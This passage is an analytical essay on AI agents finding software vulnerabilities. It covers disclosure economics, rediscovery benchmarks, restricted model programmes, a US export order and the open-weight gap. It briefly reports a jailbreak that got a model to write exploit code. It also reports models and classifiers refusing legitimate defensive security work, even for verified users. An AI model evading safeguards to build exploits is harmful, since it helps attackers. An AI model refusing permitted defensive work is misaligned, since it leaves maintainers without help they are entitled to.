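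Which side gains therefore depends on the software. Firefox updates itself and has paid engineers, so its users will probably benefit from agents. A forgotten router with an old copy of capread gets no updates, so better agents only make it easier to attack.

### Is it worth finding flaws that nobody else would find?

Reporting a flaw has a cost, because the fix and the advisory also inform attackers. If nobody else would ever have found the flaw, the researcher has caused attacks that would not have happened. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared this cost with the cost of keeping quiet. Let p be the chance that an attacker later finds the same flaw, C_pub the harm from attacks after the flaw becomes public, and C_priv the extra harm if an attacker finds it first and uses it in secret. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected harm only if

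p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose that reporting capread's flaw leads to 100 break-ins at websites that are slow to update. If an attacker finds the flaw before it is reported, there are 50 secret break-ins, and then the same 100 once the flaw becomes public. If p is the chance that an attacker finds the unreported flaw, keeping quiet leads to 150 × p break-ins on average. Reporting therefore leads to fewer break-ins only if p is above 100/150, or about 67%.

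Rescorla doubted that p was anywhere near that high. He used a US government database to see whether years of searching had made new flaws harder to find. He found no clear decline in the rate of discovery in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0. If the supply of flaws isn't visibly shrinking, it must be very large, and two people will rarely find the same one. He concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort.

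The low value of p soon drew criticism. Cramer (2004), in *Paper announcement*, objected to how Rescorla had derived it. Simon (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, wrote that in his experience people tend to find the same flaws. Rescorla replied by asking why, if so, obvious errors survive for years in popular code.

Ablon and Bogart later studied the question with unusually good data, a set of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Others found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stockpile in a typical 90-day period, about 5.7% in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them.

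These rates may underestimate p because they leave out anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret, as an attacker would. Ablon and Bogart also suggest that people who develop exploits privately may look for different flaws and use different methods than people who publish their findings.

Even a rate of 40% would not justify reporting capread's flaw under the assumptions above. But those assumptions matter as much as the rate does:

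| Situation | Break-ins after the flaw is public | Secret break-ins if an attacker is first | Reporting is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites update slowly | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Websites update slowly and attackers write exploits faster | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Most websites update automatically | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Attackers ignore most published flaws | 1.3 | 50 | 2.5% |

In this model, agents that quickly turn public fixes into exploits make reporting less attractive, because they increase the harm after publication. Faster updates have the opposite effect. Rescorla made both points and recommended automatic updates.

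The last row uses VulnCheck's finding that 1.3% of flaws found with AI are known to have been attacked. If each published flaw has only that chance of leading to the 100 break-ins, publishing a flaw leads to 1.3 break-ins on average. An attacker who searches for a flaw and finds it will probably use it, so under this assumption keeping the flaw secret looks much worse than it does in Rescorla's paper. The true attack rate is likely to be higher than 1.3%, because VulnCheck's count covers only six months.

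### What changes when agents find the same flaws?

Two people who use the same agent on the same code are more likely to find the same flaw than two people who read the code by hand. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models find flaws that another AI system has already found. Ten small, cheap models were given the files containing 95 published flaws from eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl, but no description of the flaws. A model's report counted only if it identified the same code, cause, attack condition and effect as the published flaw.

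With four passes over the code, the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws and the weakest found 38. When the models first prepared a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws, and together they found 84 of the 95.

A second search with the same model finds some flaws that the first missed. On average, a single pass found only 68% of the flaws that a model found in four passes. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two runs of each of several models on a benchmark. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the flaws that turned up in at least one run turned up in both. Attackers with the same model as a maintainer will therefore find many of the same flaws and some that the maintainer missed.

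For a flaw that an agent has found, the chance that someone else finds it has two parts:

p = P(someone searches that code) × P(their agent finds the flaw)

DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, found 62 of the 95 flaws, or 65%. Suppose the chance that someone else searches with a similar model is 90% for a popular library and 5% for an obscure package. Then p is about 59% for the library and 3% for the package. The library's p is well above the 29% threshold for the case with automatic updates, so reporting its flaw would reduce harm in that case. Several attackers searching the library with different models would raise p further.

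For the obscure package, the rediscovery rate p is still close to Rescorla's assumption. A researcher may still have reason to report the flaw, because an advisory may attract few attackers to a package that hardly anyone uses, and an attacker could start searching the package at any time. But a small rediscovery rate means the maintainer can have more time to fix the flaw.

Agents also weaken another part of Rescorla's argument. He considered the possibility that attackers eventually find every flaw, so that keeping quiet only delays the harm. Economists usually count future harm as less serious than present harm, by a discount rate d for each year. If T is the average wait in years before an attacker finds the flaw, reporting it now is better only if

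C_priv / C_pub > −T × ln(1 − d)

Rescorla estimated T at about four years. To justify reporting a flaw, an attacker's early discovery then has to be at least 12% worse than a public report at a discount rate of 3%, and 52% worse at a rate of 12%. He doubted that it was even 10% worse. If agents reduce T to six months, the required difference falls to 1.5% and 6%. Even a small amount of secret exploitation then outweighs the little time gained by keeping the flaw secret.

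### The programmes and their members

Anthropic has several levels of access. It reported in May 2026 that Project Glasswing had about 50 partners, most of which build or maintain essential software. Anthropic wrote that it gave them Mythos Preview because no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. By their own count or the model's, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software in about a month.

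The Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use Anthropic's public models without some of the usual safeguards. They must have a legitimate purpose, such as looking for vulnerabilities or testing a client's defences. But Claude Opus 5 often refused in Zhang and colleagues' tests even with verified access.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its strongest model with strict classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

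The classifiers block requests to build an exploit and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities in a program. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that a slightly disguised attack is less likely to get through. A maintainer who asks Fable 5 to audit capread may therefore get an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards protect against misuse partly by making the model less useful for defence.

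After Glasswing, OpenAI launched two programmes of its own, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI also limits GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, which blocked even the private games in SRE-Bench.

### The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government order can abruptly end access to a model. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

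The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

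If these tests are right, the order did little to keep that particular ability from attackers, who could have downloaded Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and the government had not published its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* criticised this secrecy, called the order's breadth unprecedented, and asked why the government had singled out Anthropic's models.

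The order relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown doubts that those powers extend so far. Commerce had previously not treated the use of software on a remote server as an export, as long as the user received no source code or technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. This precedent matters to research teams with foreign members, because the same reasoning could require a licence for a foreign colleague in the same office to use an American model.

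The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, it withdrew the requirement for both models, in a letter stating that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, but only a set of US organisations had regained Mythos 5 by then. Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

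The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

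Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily others can learn the technique. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same. A published scale would give governments a clearer reason to act, although the companies drafting it sell the models whose jailbreaks it would rate.

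The episode also shows that a sudden restriction can hurt defenders more than attackers. Glasswing's defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, but the restriction did not affect attackers using open-weight models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or make users keep its safeguards, because they run it on their own machines. Restricting the strongest models can therefore only delay attackers until open-weight models catch up. How long the delay lasts depends on the task.

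Open-weight models are already good at recognising many flaws when given the right files. In HoF-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash found only three fewer of the 95 flaws than the best proprietary model tested, and GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller open-weight model, found 40. None of the ten models tested was among the most capable available. Most of the flaws they missed were in C code. The best model found all 24 flaws in JavaScript projects but only 28 of 45 in C projects.

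Choosing the files in advance removed much of the work, as it did in Fort's earlier tests. The test files had a median of 911 lines for each flaw, while a real project may have hundreds of thousands. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, which sells a competing system and discovered all 95 flaws. The flaws were public by the time of the test, so some models' training data might have included descriptions of them.

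A test on harder flaws gave much weaker results. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and FFmpeg. Each model got the right files and three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in one, and an early preview of the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists is for a version of Opus 4 from May 2025, so this result is poor evidence about Opus 4.7.

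None of the three found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw or FFmpeg's confusion over slice numbers. The models often quickly settled on another plausible problem in the same file. In Fort's test, an open-weight model understood the OpenBSD flaw when he isolated the relevant code, but here the models had to find it in a file of 4,461 lines. Knowing the right file therefore isn't always enough. The results probably understate what open-weight models can do now, because Kimi K2 is an old model and each attempt had a small budget.

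The gap between open-weight models and the strongest models is wider for building attacks than for finding flaws. In ExploitGym and ExploitBench, open-weight models built almost no working attacks, while Mythos Preview built many. Restricting access to the strongest models may therefore delay attackers who need finished exploits, but it does much less to stop them from finding flaws.

Restricting a model helps only if defenders use the delay to fix flaws. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, maintainers would repair 400 to 700 flaws in that time at the pace seen between May and November 2026, about three a day. Anthropic had reported about 4,460 flaws that still had no known fix, so restricting a model without also paying for repairs would leave most of them open when the delay ended.

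### Does restriction favour large companies?

Small projects and independent researchers can reasonably object that access goes to companies the AI developer already knows. A large bank can have the best model search its software months before an unpaid maintainer can, and an independent researcher may find flaws that no partner company would look for. Restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to check the developers' claims.

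The groups that handle the findings can widen the gap. Infosecurity Magazine describes Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, whose members use restricted models to find flaws and pool what they find. Chainguard repairs the code privately and gives members the repaired versions before the flaws become public. If Athena found capread's flaw, a member bank could be safe while a small website was still exposed. Similarly, the top level of Lightwell, a programme run by IBM and Red Hat, is for customers who already have access to a model such as Mythos and have flaws to report.

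The Atlantic Council warns AI companies against treating open-source projects as a testing ground and using the flaws they find to win business customers. It asks them to publish more about their searches, such as what each discovery cost and which kinds of project have the most flaws.

Anthropic responds that its partners maintain software that billions of people use, so their repairs also protect people outside the programme. This argument works well for shared libraries, where a public fix reaches everyone, but less well for a company's private systems. Anthropic also supports open-source maintainers through its Claude for Open Source programme, and IBM offers part of Lightwell free to leading universities and non-profit organisations. Athena's members say they coordinate disclosure with the original projects, so others should eventually receive the fixes too.

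Small projects can also find many flaws with cheap public models. In HoF-Bench, twelve passes with three inexpensive models found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66, while the best single model found 65 for $128. But the models that prepared a briefing on the code reported an average of 4.1 distinct problems for every known flaw they found. Someone would have to check them all, so a small project may need a person to sort the reports more than it needs a stronger model.

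Granting access based on people's roles would be fairer than granting it based on the size of their organization. The maintainer of a widely used library should qualify even if nobody pays for the work. The agent's developer can check a project's public history to confirm who maintains it, and can limit a maintainer's first searches to that project's code. Independent researchers who don't maintain a project would need another way to qualify, such as a record of past reports or the support of a project that wants their help.

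Developers also don't have to give everyone the same abilities. A maintainer usually needs an agent that can find a flaw, trigger it and suggest a repair. Far fewer people need one that can build a complete attack. The tests of open-weight models support restricting attack-building more tightly than flaw-finding, because attackers already have tools that find many flaws, while the strongest models still have a large lead in exploiting them. Restricting access based on the request alone would be imperfect, since an attacker can also start from a crash or a suggested repair. Anthropic's classifiers currently block much of the maintainer's work along with the attacker's, so checking who is asking matters.
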